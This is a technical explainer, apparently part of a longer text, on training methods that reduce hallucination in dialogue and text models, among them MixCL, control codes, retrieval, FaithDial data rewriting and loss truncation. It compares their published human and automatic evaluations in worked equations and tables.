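$$\ell_{\text{mix}} = -\sum_{j} \big[\phi_j \log p_j + (1-\phi_j)\log(1-p_j)\big]$$

The first part is the likelihood loss and the second is the unlikelihood penalty. With invented probabilities, and leaving out the commas, the sentence costs:

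| Token | Label | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | 1 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| was | 1 | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| born | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| and | 1 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| raised | 1 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| in | 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Montreal | 0 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Quebec | 0 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Canada | 0 | 0.9 | 2.30 |

The six original words add 3.50 to the loss, and the three swapped words add 3.58. The plain unlikelihood penalty would also add 6.95 for the six original words, which MixCL instead trains the model to produce.

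The table also shows that the penalty has a new weakness, as it falls mostly on a correct word. "Montreal" makes the sentence false but accounts for only a tenth of the penalty. Almost two thirds falls on "Canada", which the model rightly predicts after "Montreal, Quebec". Later methods are more selective. For the false claim that "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", *BALTO* (2026) penalises only the figure. *Mask-DPO* (2025) works on whole sentences. It trains on pairs of better and worse replies, and ignores the correct sentences in the worse reply and the incorrect ones in the better reply.

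MixCL also has the "horses" problem of unlikelihood training. The word "Paris" does not occur in the mixed sentence, so the penalty on "Montreal" raises the probability of "London" as well. The probability of "Paris" is raised directly only by examples in which the swap changed a different part of the sentence, or by the other two terms of the objective. Using eight negatives helps because it penalizes more of the wrong cities, and the model's own statements are likely to contain the wrong cities to which it gives the highest probability.

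### The full objective

The complete training objective has three weighted terms:

$$J = \alpha_1 L_{\text{likelihood}} + \alpha_2 L_{\text{mix}} + \alpha_3 L_{\text{Wikipedia}}$$

$L_{\text{likelihood}}$ applies to the human replies, and $L_{\text{mix}}$, the contrastive term, sums the mixed loss over all pairs of positives and negatives. $L_{\text{Wikipedia}}$ repeats BART's pretraining task, restoring damaged passages of Wikipedia, to keep the model from forgetting facts while it learns to converse. The weights of the three terms, in that order, start at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and change linearly to 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The contrastive term's weight therefore rises from 0.75 times that of the likelihood loss to equal it, while the protection against forgetting is phased out.

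Sun and colleagues attach a different instruction to each loss term, "Response generation" for the replies and "Knowledge identification" for the mixed sentences. The contrastive term is therefore never applied to conversational replies, and can improve them only through the parameters that the tasks share.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar topics

Some benefit did carry over. Sun and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and measured Knowledge F1:

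| Version of MixCL | Seen topics | Unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 22.3 | 18.0 |
| Without model-written negatives | 21.7 | 17.5 |
| Random negatives | 20.8 | 17.4 |
| Without the contrastive term | 19.1 | 16.9 |

The contrastive term added 3.2 points on seen topics but only 1.1 on unseen topics, which is unsurprising because the method can only correct statements about things that come up in training. Even random negatives gave about half of the gain on seen topics.

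The human ratings are more informative than Knowledge F1, which does not measure truth and compares replies with the same kind of sentence that the contrastive term trains the model on. Three experts rated replies to 100 conversations on seen topics and 100 on unseen topics, using Google to check the facts. They scored factuality as 0 or 1 and relevance from 0 to 2, and agreed substantially (a Fleiss' kappa above 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement). KnowBART, the comparison system with retrieval, uses one network to select Wikipedia text and another to write the reply from it.

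| | Factuality, seen | Factuality, unseen | Relevance, seen | Relevance, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.76 | 0.82 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| MixCL | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.55 | 1.53 |
| KnowBART | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.57 | 1.56 |
| Human reply | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.85 | 1.85 |

With 100 replies per system, the difference between two systems' ratings has a standard error of about 5 points, assuming the ratings are independent. The 13-point gain on seen topics is therefore probably real, but the 5-point gain on unseen topics could be chance. The comparison is also between BART and the whole of MixCL, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the contrastive term. Relevance, the other problem in the audit, barely improved.

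Some of the published examples look weaker than the scores. Sun and colleagues present one reply as a good use of knowledge, although it includes the claim that hot yoga has "been around since the 5th and 6th centuries BCE". That date belongs to yoga in general, and hot yoga is a twentieth-century style. They do mark another reply as non-factual, which includes the claim that the Winnipeg Fire Department is one of the largest in the world.

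The gap to retrieval is clearer in the automatic scores. When KnowBART had to search all of Wikipedia, its Knowledge F1 was 21.3 on seen topics, slightly below MixCL's, but 22.5 on unseen topics, well above MixCL's 18.0. But MixCL runs about five times as fast as the best retrieval systems in the comparison because it skips the search.

### Ranking whole replies

Lan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FactGen*, apply a contrastive loss to complete texts that the model wrote. They first fine-tune BART in the usual way and let it write 16 candidates for each input. A checker then ranks the candidates from most to least consistent with the source. With $y_i$ as the candidate in rank $i$ and $f(y)$ as its log-probability adjusted for length, the loss is

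$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j>i} \max\big(0,\; f(y_j) - f(y_i) + (j-i)\,\lambda\big)$$

Suppose the model gives a score of −1.2 to the candidate the checker ranks first and −0.9 to the one it ranks second. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss for this pair is 0.4. Once the first candidate leads by 0.1, the loss is zero and no longer widens the gap. The unlikelihood penalty, by contrast, keeps lowering the probability of the unwanted text until it reaches zero. Lan and colleagues add the contrastive term to the likelihood loss with a weight of 100. They also change the pretraining so that the model learns to restore sentences that the rest of a document implies.

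For dialogue, Lan and colleagues used Dialogue NLI as a ranking test. The model is given a persona and a conversation and ranks 31 possible replies: the human one, ten that the persona implies, ten that contradict it and ten chosen at random. A contradictory reply came first in 30.6% of cases, down from 40.4% for BART. Implied replies came first more often (37.3%, up from 30.8%), but so did random ones (about 18%, up from about 12%), and the human reply came first less often (14.2%, down from 16.6%). Lan and colleagues did not have people judge any generated dialogue.

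Their news summaries improved most on FactCC, the checker used to rank the candidates, where the score rose from 22.5 to 37.4. On two other checkers, SummaC rose from 37.2 to 40.3 and QuestEval fell slightly from 45.9 to 45.6. With the ranking loss alone and ordinary pretraining, FactCC rose even further, to 41.0, while QuestEval dropped to 44.4. Human judges who compared summaries of 100 articles found a much smaller improvement than the FactCC scores suggested. They rated the new summary more factual than BART's in 28.5% of comparisons, less factual in 12% and equally factual in the rest.

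### Forgetting

Sun and colleagues suspect that forgetting explains why MixCL trails retrieval on unseen topics, and they name it as the method's main limitation. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, measured the effect directly. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts it had known before the fine-tuning. Accuracy on these other facts reached 93% early in training, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed stable.

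Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly damage old facts about similar things. After learning that a fictional city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When random codes replaced the city-like names, a million new facts caused almost no forgetting. The researchers did not test penalties on false facts, but MixCL deliberately works on names of the same type, so it may well cause this kind of damage.

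Their remedy is another auxiliary loss. A KL penalty charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a frozen earlier copy, the reference model:

$$L = L_{\text{likelihood}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p_\theta\big)$$

With this term, accuracy on the old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned the new ones almost as well as before. MixCL's Wikipedia term has the same purpose, but its weight falls to zero by the end of training.

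### Retrieval as the alternative

The main alternative is to let the model look facts up. In the systems of Shuster and colleagues, a neural network turns every passage of Wikipedia into a list of numbers, once and in advance. A second network does the same for the conversation, and the system fetches the passages whose numbers match best, usually five. In the design called RAG, the probability of a reply is an average over the fetched passages $z$:

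$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

The search score $p_\eta(z \mid x)$ is part of this formula, so the ordinary likelihood loss also trains the search. Training raises the score of passages that make the human reply more probable, without any added factuality term.

How a system combines passages affects how often it hallucinates. A variant of RAG that averages across passages separately at every word can take a name from one passage and a date from another. Human judges found hallucinations in 17.0% of its replies, compared with 9.6% when each passage had to support a whole reply. The best design, FiD-RAG, lets the model read all five passages at once and reduced the rate to 7.9%. However, judges found only 78.0% of FiD-RAG's replies engaging, compared with 85.5% of plain BART's.

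These percentages can't be compared directly with MixCL's ratings. Sun and colleagues' experts rated 18% of BART's replies on unseen topics as non-factual, while Shuster and colleagues reported 68.2%. The two teams fine-tuned BART separately, and Shuster's judges had to flag a reply if any part of it was wrong or mixed up ideas. On Knowledge F1, which allows a rough comparison, FiD-RAG scored 29.6 on seen topics and 27.8 on unseen topics, against 22.3 and 18.0 for MixCL, although the metric favours systems that can copy.

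Retrieval has its clearest advantage when facts change. FiD-RAG's answer about Henry gave the right year of birth but listed him as the current manager of Monaco, which was true when the researchers' copy of Wikipedia was made but soon became outdated. A developer can fix this error by loading a newer copy. A MixCL model would need more training, at the risk of forgetting what it had already learned. If Henry joined a club that had been used as a negative example, the earlier training would also have made the new correct answer less likely.

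In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on three older models of about 7 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions about events of 2024. Without further training or retrieval, the models answered 28% to 33% correctly, where guessing gives 25%. Further training on texts about the events added 4 to 7 points, and retrieval added 38 to 43. Training on question-and-answer pairs did better still, at 81% to 88%. However, those models only had to pick an option with a purpose-built classifier, and they had been trained on questions about the same events, so the result is weak evidence about open conversation.

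Retrieval does not stop newer models from hallucinating either. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models difficult questions about law, medicine, research and programming over three turns. Outside programming, they checked claims against the sources the models cited. Web search lowered the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode from 53.8% to 38.2%. On research questions, search reduced wrong references to 6% or 7% of claims, but the cited source still failed to support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found.

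## Control codes that ask for grounded replies

A model can fail to use the right sentence even when it is in the input, partly because the human replies it was trained on often did not use the evidence either. In the training data of Wizard of Wikipedia, 44% of the wizards' replies use the first person, and an entailment classifier classifies only 23% of all the wizards' replies as implied by the evidence. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, kept all of these replies and did not change the likelihood loss. They added labels, called control codes, to the input to describe how closely each human reply follows its evidence. When the model is in use, they always set these codes to the most faithful kind.

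Filippova (2020) had already made the idea work on a simpler task in *Controlled Hallucinations*, training a small network to turn tables of facts into one-sentence biographies. Each training table was preceded by one of five tags showing how much of the human-written sentence the table did not support. When the tag was set to the lowest level, human raters judged 76% or 66% of the generated sentences faithful, depending on how the tags had been computed, compared with 51% for the same network without tags.

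### Labelling and training

Rashkin and colleagues give each training reply three labels. The first records whether the reply contains a first-person singular pronoun, according to a word list. The second records whether the reply falls in the top, middle or bottom third of the training set for overlap precision, the share of its words that also occur in the evidence. The third records whether the evidence entails the reply, according to a classifier trained on MNLI, a general natural language inference (NLI) dataset. "Neutral" and "contradiction" both count as not entailed.

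One training conversation is about Wake Forest University, and the evidence is a sentence identifying the Demon Deacons as its football team. The wizard replied that Wake Forest always seems to be playing on television, "even though I live in Texas". Only 3 of the reply's 17 words ("Wake", "Forest" and "in") occur in the evidence. Its labels would therefore be first person, low overlap and, if the classifier is right, not entailed. The model reads these labels, the evidence and the conversation, and learns to produce the wizard's remark. With $c$ for the labels, $e$ for the evidence and $x$ now for the conversation alone, the loss is

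$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid c, e, x, y_{<t})$$

Training still uses the likelihood loss, but with the labels added to the input. Training on the remark about Texas still makes similar remarks more likely, but mainly when the input includes labels for that kind of remark. When the model is used, the developer supplies the labels for no first person, high overlap and entailed, and the model should write something closer to the sentence about the Demon Deacons.

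The effect of a perfectly learned code follows from the definition of conditional probability. The labels are a fixed function of the reply and the evidence, $c = g(y, e)$, so

$$p(y \mid x, e, c) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(y \mid x, e)}{p(c \mid x, e)} & \text{if } g(y,e) = c \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose 23% of the replies people would give in some situation would be labelled "entailed". Setting that label multiplies the probability of each of these replies by 1/0.23, or about 4.3, and removes all the others. The code adds no knowledge and does not change the relative probabilities of the remaining replies.

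### Results

Rashkin and colleagues applied the method to the pretrained language models GPT-2 and T5. They gave the models the correct evidence sentence, so the experiment measures faithfulness but not the search for evidence. They also tried resampling, in which the system generates up to ten replies and stops when one passes all three checks. The table shows T5's results on seen topics. Three people rated each of 100 replies per system from 1 to 5.

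| T5 | Predicted entailment | Overlap precision | Relevance (human) | Faithfulness (human) | Objectivity (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No codes | 45.1% | 64.0 | 4.84 | 3.66 | 2.82 |
| Codes | 89.0% | 84.3 | 4.66 | 4.64 | 4.53 |
| Resampling only | 74.7% | 73.3 | 4.77 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| Codes and resampling | 94.0% | 85.0 | 4.82 | 4.42 | 4.30 |
| Trained on grounded replies only | 91.9% | 85.6 | not rated | not rated | not rated |

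The codes nearly doubled predicted entailment and raised human ratings of faithfulness by almost one point. Results on unseen topics were about the same (89.8% predicted entailment with codes), whereas MixCL's gains shrank on such topics. A code controls how the model uses the evidence, and that evidence is in the input whether or not the topic is familiar.

The codes may not have been needed. For the model in the bottom row, Rashkin and colleagues discarded every training reply that failed any of the three checks and trained T5 without codes on the remaining 12,000 or so of 73,571. Predicted entailment was higher than with codes alone. They consider codes more flexible, since one model can produce several styles. Filippova had found that training on only the cleanest fifth of the data gave much poorer sentences, but that network had no pretraining, whereas T5 could already write fluently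 and probably needed fewer examples.

### Circular measurements

The automatic scores in the table are partly circular because they use the same three measures that set the codes in training. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that their models have an advantage on these metrics and rely more on the human ratings. The human ratings also show an improvement, but they do not always agree with the classifier. Adding resampling to the codes raised predicted entailment by 5 points, while human-rated faithfulness fell from 4.64 to 4.42.

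Overlap precision can miss a direct contradiction. If the evidence is "Henry did not win the award" and the reply is "Henry did win the award", every word of the reply occurs in the evidence, so precision is 100%. Rashkin and colleagues mention the dropped "not" as a drawback of the measure. The entailment label is supposed to catch such cases, but classifiers of this type also rely on shared words. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) tested them on about 12,000 model-written replies that people had labelled. Unsupported replies that copied much of the evidence were very likely to pass as supported, so the overlap and entailment labels tend to fail on the same replies. The MNLI-trained classifier of the same design scored an F1 of only 36.4 out of 100. This score is somewhat unfair because the test equated "neutral" with bland replies such as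 "I'm not sure", whereas Rashkin and colleagues only needed to separate entailed replies from everything else.

The three measures also fail to take the user's question into account. In one conversation, the user asks whether the boxer George Foreman invented the grill named after him, and the evidence credits the concept to Michael Boehm. An earlier dialogue system replied "yes, the concept was created by michael boehm of batavia, illinois". Only "yes" is wrong, and the other ten words come from the evidence. GPT-2 with the control codes made the same mistake.

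### What other researchers found

A later audit, *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022), found a large drop in hallucinations, but also a side effect that had barely shown up in the original ratings. Two linguists classified 200 replies from each system. They counted anything the evidence did not support as a hallucination, including opinions and true facts from elsewhere. They called a reply uncooperative if the evidence supported it but it did not fit the conversation.

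| Wizard of Wikipedia | Human replies | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly or partly hallucinated | 62.0% | 81.2% | 36.0% |
| Supported but uncooperative | 8.5% | 3.6% | 42.0% |
| Supported and cooperative | 24.1% | 11.7% | 19.5% |

Hallucinations fell by 45 points, but most of the replies that replaced them were uncooperative, and many copied much or all of the evidence. The share of replies that were both supported and cooperative rose by only about 8 points and stayed below the human level. In one of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, a user says they have no sense of balance and find even riding a bicycle hard. GPT-2's reply is sympathetic without control codes, but with them it says that people have also used unicycles in activities similar to mountain biking.

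On two other datasets, the codes reduced the hallucination rate from about 80% to 67.0% (CMU-DoG) and 65.2% (TopicalChat), roughly the same as in the human replies there. The evidence in those datasets is at least 200 words long, compared with 27 in Wizard of Wikipedia, so there is more room for errors in both the labels and the model's replies.

T5 gained less from the codes in a separate retest. *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) used a hallucination detector trained on human labels that had played no part in setting the codes. It flagged 46.5% of T5's replies without codes and 45.2% with them. Human raters saw a larger drop, from 55.8% to 44.2%, but their scores for cooperativeness fell from 2.97 to 1.97 on what the paper describes as a scale from 1 to 4. (Another published score, 0.92, is below that scale's minimum, so the ratings need some caution.) The test conversations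 differ from the original ones, but the 12-point drop found by human raters is still far smaller than the 44-point drop in replies that the classifier counted as non-entailed in the original experiment. The codes do make replies more faithful, but the original automatic scores for T5 probably exaggerate the gain.

### Requests and checks

A control code is a request that the model may fail to carry out. During training, the codes always describe a reply that someone has already written, but in use the developer sets them before any reply exists, even in conversations where no good reply would match them. When one user asks which countries have their own version of *Dancing with the Stars*, T5 with codes answers "british, uk, england, and japan", although the evidence only mentions "several international television series". The loss does not penalise this. The model learned how replies labelled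 "entailed" tend to look, including any unsupported replies that the classifier had labelled that way by mistake.

Resampling applies the check to each reply the model writes and needs no retraining. With unlimited attempts, it would produce the distribution in the formula above, with the model's own probabilities in place of the human ones, and every reply it returned would pass the check. If the number of attempts is limited, they may all fail. If each reply passes independently with probability $s$, ten attempts all fail with probability $(1-s)^{10}$, which is 0.3% for $s = 0.45$ but 35% for $s = 0.1$.

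With resampling alone, 25.3% of T5's final replies did not count as entailed. Any reply that passed the check would have counted as entailed, so these must have come from conversations where all ten attempts failed. With codes and resampling together, the share was 6.0%. The codes make a passing reply more likely on each attempt, and the check removes many of the remaining failures. But resampling relies entirely on the classifier's verdict, so the system would deliver "yes, the concept was created by Michael Boehm" if that reply passed, even with attempts left.

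### Asking for a level of factuality

The labels so far describe a style of reply. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a number, so a user can ask for a biography in which, say, at least 90% of the claims are true. The model gets no evidence and has to rely on what it learned in training. The score is claim precision measured against Wikipedia, so this experiment concerns factuality.

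No dataset contained biographies written to a requested level, so Gong and colleagues made one from the output of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

1. Mistral writes a biography without any instruction about accuracy.
2. GPT-4 splits it into separate claims.
3. Mistral reads each claim and judges whether it is true or false. The probability it gives to "True" serves as its confidence in the claim.
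4. If the biography falls short of the target $c$, the procedure removes the claim with the lowest confidence, then the next lowest, until the share of claims that Wikipedia supports reaches $c$.
5. GPT-4 joins the remaining claims into a paragraph, keeping the original wording where it can.

If seven of the ten claims in Mistral's first draft are true, the draft serves unchanged as the training example for every target up to 70%. To reach 80%, the procedure removes claims, starting with the one Mistral was least confident about. Removing two false claims leaves seven true ones out of eight, or 87.5%, but if Mistral was least confident about a true claim, the procedure removes correct information. Gong and colleagues repeated this for ten targets from 10% to 100% and obtained 3,302 training examples from the biographies of 450 people. They then fine-tuned Mistral on these examples, with the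 target written into the prompt, and tested it on biographies of 183 other people.

| Share of biographies that met the target | 80% true | 90% true | 100% true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no target in the prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Original model, target in the prompt | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained model, target in the prompt | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Asking the original model for accuracy had no effect. Training helped, but even at its best the model missed the target in more than three out of four cases. The gain at 80% is about five biographies and could be due to chance.

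The last column shows an odd result. A biography with no false claims also meets the 80% and 90% targets, so a user who wanted 90% accuracy would have done better to ask for 100%, which gave at least 23.6% success instead of 12.6%. Average accuracy did rise with the number requested, so the model learned to be more cautious when asked for a higher number, but it did not learn what the numbers mean. The figures are also circular in the same way as those of Rashkin and colleagues, because the same Wikipedia check selected the training examples and graded the test.

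It is harder to establish how much information replies lose, because Gong and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of claims but give no figures for the loss. The plot shows fewer claims as accuracy rises. At equal accuracy, the trained model makes slightly more claims than the original, a gap they describe as not large. Their introduction defines informativeness as the number of correct claims relative to length, but their evaluation counts all claims, so a false claim also adds to a reply's informativeness.

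### Enforcing the level with a reward

Neither the codes nor Gong and colleagues' training penalises a reply for missing the requested level. A reward can. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried this with a prompt that tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold $p$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $p/(1-p)$ points, which is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. If the model's answer is right with probability $q$, the expected reward for answering is

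$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

This is positive exactly when $q$ is greater than $p$, so answering is worthwhile only above the requested level. In practice, the trained model behaved almost identically at every threshold.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a routine step in GRPO, the training algorithm. GRPO draws a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the answers in a group are wrong and half are "I don't know". The reward for "I don't know" is 0, while the reward for a wrong answer is −1 at a threshold of 50% and −9 at 90%. After the division, the values are −1 and +1 at both thresholds, so the ninefold difference in the penalty is gone. The same happens in any group with only two different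 rewards, and few groups had three.

He and colleagues therefore dropped the division. To keep the largest penalties from dominating training, they multiplied all the rewards for a given threshold by a factor that shrinks as $p$ grows, which leaves the rule for when to answer unchanged. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions that a 4-billion-parameter model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the requested 90%. He and colleagues note that the derivation describes an ideal model and does not guarantee results in practice, since a real model's confidence may not match its chance of being right.

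That mismatch was worst on short factual questions. The model met every target on school mathematics, but on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge, its accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below the requested level. A model trained without any reward for abstaining fell short by 39 points.

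## Correcting the training data instead of the loss

Control codes leave unsupported human replies in the training data. Developers can also rewrite these replies, skip them during training, or give more weight to the words that come from the evidence. How much any of these methods can help depends on how many replies are unsupported.

### What people wrote and what models made of it

Dziri and colleagues counted them in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, the audit that also tested control codes. The two linguists who judged the models' replies also compared 200 human replies from each of three training sets with the evidence each writer had seen. One of the models, DoHA, is a version of BART that processes the evidence and the conversation with separate attention mechanisms.

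| | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies, entirely hallucinated | 19.7% | 61.4% | 46.8% |
| Human replies, entirely or partly hallucinated | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2, entirely hallucinated | 66.0% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-2, entirely or partly hallucinated | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA, entirely or partly hallucinated | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |

The linguists agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 on Wizard of Wikipedia). Four crowdworkers who labelled a further 4,000 replies from that dataset found an even higher rate of hallucination, 74.4%. The gap is too large to be sampling error, so the crowdworkers were probably stricter.

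Most of these hallucinations are harmless in a human conversation. About half of those in Wizard of Wikipedia, and more in the other two datasets, were opinions, feelings or personal experiences. Given a sentence about time-travel stories, one wizard replied that their favourite version was in a Harry Potter book. That was presumably true of the person who wrote it, but it would be false coming from a model that had learned to write such replies. When a user asked GPT-2 about cinematography, it replied that it was studying the subject and had been taking photographs "for over 15 years now".

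GPT-2 also hallucinated in 15 to 19 percentage points more of its replies than the people it imitated. In Wizard of Wikipedia, the people mostly used the evidence and added something to it, whereas two thirds of GPT-2's replies had no support in the evidence. With 200 replies on each side, the standard error of the difference is between 4 and 5 points, so GPT-2's increase is probably real, but DoHA's increase of 6.5 points on Wizard of Wikipedia could be chance. The comparison is slightly uneven because the human replies came from the training sets and the model replies from the test sets. Dziri and colleagues suggest several causes, including exposure bias and random word sampling, but did not test them.

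### Rewriting the replies

In *FaithDial*, Dziri and colleagues had ten trained crowdworkers repair part of Wizard of Wikipedia. The workers replaced unsupported content with information the evidence supported. They also added content to empty replies such as "That's nice" and rewrote replies that were supported but ignored the user. They had to rephrase the evidence, and automatic checks stopped them from copying passages of it. If the evidence did not answer the user's question, they had to say so in the new reply and then offer something relevant.

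In one conversation, a user who is afraid of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. In the original, the wizard says it loves to surf. In the rewritten version, it says it is a bot and cannot surf, then describes how a surfer rides a wave, which is the subject of the evidence. The user originally went on to ask where the wizard likes to surf. That question no longer made sense, so the workers changed it too.

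The edited dataset has 5,649 conversations with 50,761 turns. The workers changed 84.7% of the wizards' replies and 28.1% of the other speakers' turns. Three new workers then judged 500 of the edited replies and found 94.4% of them faithful, compared with 20.9% in the original dataset.

Dziri and colleagues retested control codes on T5 as part of a larger comparison. They trained T5 on the original and the rewritten conversations, with and without added training methods. Three people rated each of 200 replies per system and scored cooperativeness from 1 to 4. All the replies were to conversations from the rewritten test set.

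| Training method | Hallucinated, original data | Hallucinated, rewritten data | Cooperativeness, original data | Cooperativeness, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood loss only | 55.8% | 23.2% | 2.97 | 3.63 |
| Control codes | 44.2% | 20.8% | 1.97 | 2.55 |
| Loss truncation | 42.5% | 24.2% | 2.87 | 3.59 |
| Contrastive term | not possible | 19.9% | not possible | 3.79 |

Loss truncation skips training examples with a high loss. The contrastive term trains the model to distinguish the faithful reply from up to eight hallucinated ones, so it needs the rewritten replies as positive examples.

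Rewriting the training data lowered the hallucination rate by 32.6 points without any change to the loss. On the original data, control codes lowered the rate by 11.6 points and loss truncation by 13.3. On the rewritten data, control codes lowered it by only 2.4 points and loss truncation raised it by 1.0, while the contrastive term lowered it by 3.3. The rewriting alone accounts for about nine tenths of the 35.9-point gap between the worst and best systems in the table. The added methods seem to have worked mainly by compensating for bad targets, which the rewriting removed.

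The paper marks even the 0.9-point gap between control codes and the contrastive term as statistically significant. That is hard to believe, because with 200 replies per system the standard error of such a difference is about 4 points. The effect of the data is far larger than that, and it can't come from more training examples, since the rewritten set is only about a third the size of the original.

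Part of the gain could still come from testing on conversations in the same style as the new training data. Tests on other conversations suggest that most of it does not:

| Test conversations | Hallucinated, T5 trained on that dataset | Hallucinated, T5 trained on FaithDial |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| TopicalChat | 71.4% | 41.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 68.4% | 48.4% |

On TopicalChat and CMU-DoG, the replies also became slightly less cooperative. Even on the corrected dataset's own test set, T5 hallucinated in 23.2% of replies, although only about 6% of the replies in its training data were hallucinated. Different people judged the two samples, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that models still amplify the errors that remain in corrected data.

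The automatic scores understate how often the model still hallucinates. The hallucination detector from the retest flagged only 4.3% of the replies from T5 trained on the rewritten data, less than a fifth of the rate that people found. The detector was trained with original hallucinated replies as bad examples and faithful replies, many of them rewritten, as good ones, so it may have learned to recognise the workers' writing style as well as faithfulness.

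### Skipping the replies with the highest loss

Rewriting takes a lot of human labour. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, proposed a less laborious remedy that uses the model's own loss to identify bad targets. In a sample of 300 news headlines from Gigaword, a dataset for summarising articles, they found that 35% contained facts missing from the text supplied to the model. One headline about a Microsoft product added that it would be available on "Thursday". The average loss was 34.3 for such headlines and 20.5 for the rest, because nothing in the input helps a model predict the extra fact.

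Training starts on all the data, because early losses are a poor guide to which examples are bad. The program then records the last 10,000 losses and skips every example whose loss falls in the top share $c$. The model has already learned something about fluent writing from the skipped examples, but they no longer train it to invent days of the week.

Kang and Hashimoto also give a guarantee. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the model's text and human text. It is 0 if no classifier could tell the two apart and 1 if a perfect classifier could always do so. If $p_t$ is the distribution of human text that remains after removing a share $c$, and $\hat p$ is the model's distribution, then

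$$d^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, \hat p) + 2c + c^2$$

With $c = 0$, this is Pinsker's inequality, and the right-hand side becomes infinite if the model gives even one human text a probability of zero. Dropping that text makes the bound finite again. But $d$ can never exceed 1, and the last two terms alone exceed 1 once $c$ is above about 0.41. Kang and Hashimoto used $c = 0.6$ for their headlines. At that value the inequality holds for any model, so only the experiment supports the method there.

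Crowdworkers gave the resulting headlines an average factuality score of 3.79, compared with 3.63 for human headlines and 3.51 for ordinary training with beam search, which looks for the most probable output. However, this test combined loss truncation with a second filter, which sampled many headlines and kept one from the most probable tenth. Truncation alone raised a quality score based on human judgments from 0.58 to 0.70 and lowered the diversity score from 0.98 to 0.88. Adding the filter lowered diversity to 0.12.

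A high loss is also an imperfect sign of a bad target, since a true but unusual fact can have a high loss and a common misconception can have a low one. Most replies in Wizard of Wikipedia are hallucinated, and Dziri and colleagues suspect that models learn these more easily than faithful ones. If so, many hallucinated replies have a low loss, and truncation keeps them. Truncation still reduced T5's hallucinations on that data by 13.3 points, so the loss must help identify some bad targets, but rewriting the replies reduced hallucinations far more.

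### Weighting individual words

Skipping a whole reply also wastes good material, since 42.3% of the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia mix supported and unsupported content. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Dialogs via Focus Learning*, keep every reply and put more weight on the words most closely related to the evidence. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. The relevance $r_t$ of a token is the cosine similarity between its embedding and the average embedding of the evidence, and its weight is

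$$w_t = 1 - \ln(1 - r_t + 0.01)$$

A token with a relevance of 0 gets a weight of 0.99, and tokens with relevances of 0.5 and 0.9 get 1.67 and 3.21. Deng and colleagues describe this as scaling the loss, but their formula multiplies the raw scores $h_t$ from which the model computes its probabilities:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log\big[\mathrm{softmax}(w_t\, h_t)\big]_{y_t}$$

Suppose only two words are possible and the weight is 2. The weight raises the loss from 1.31 to 2.13 if the model gives the right word a probability of 0.27, but lowers it from 0.31 to 0.13 if that probability is already 0.73. Training therefore concentrates on the evidence-related words that the model still gets wrong.

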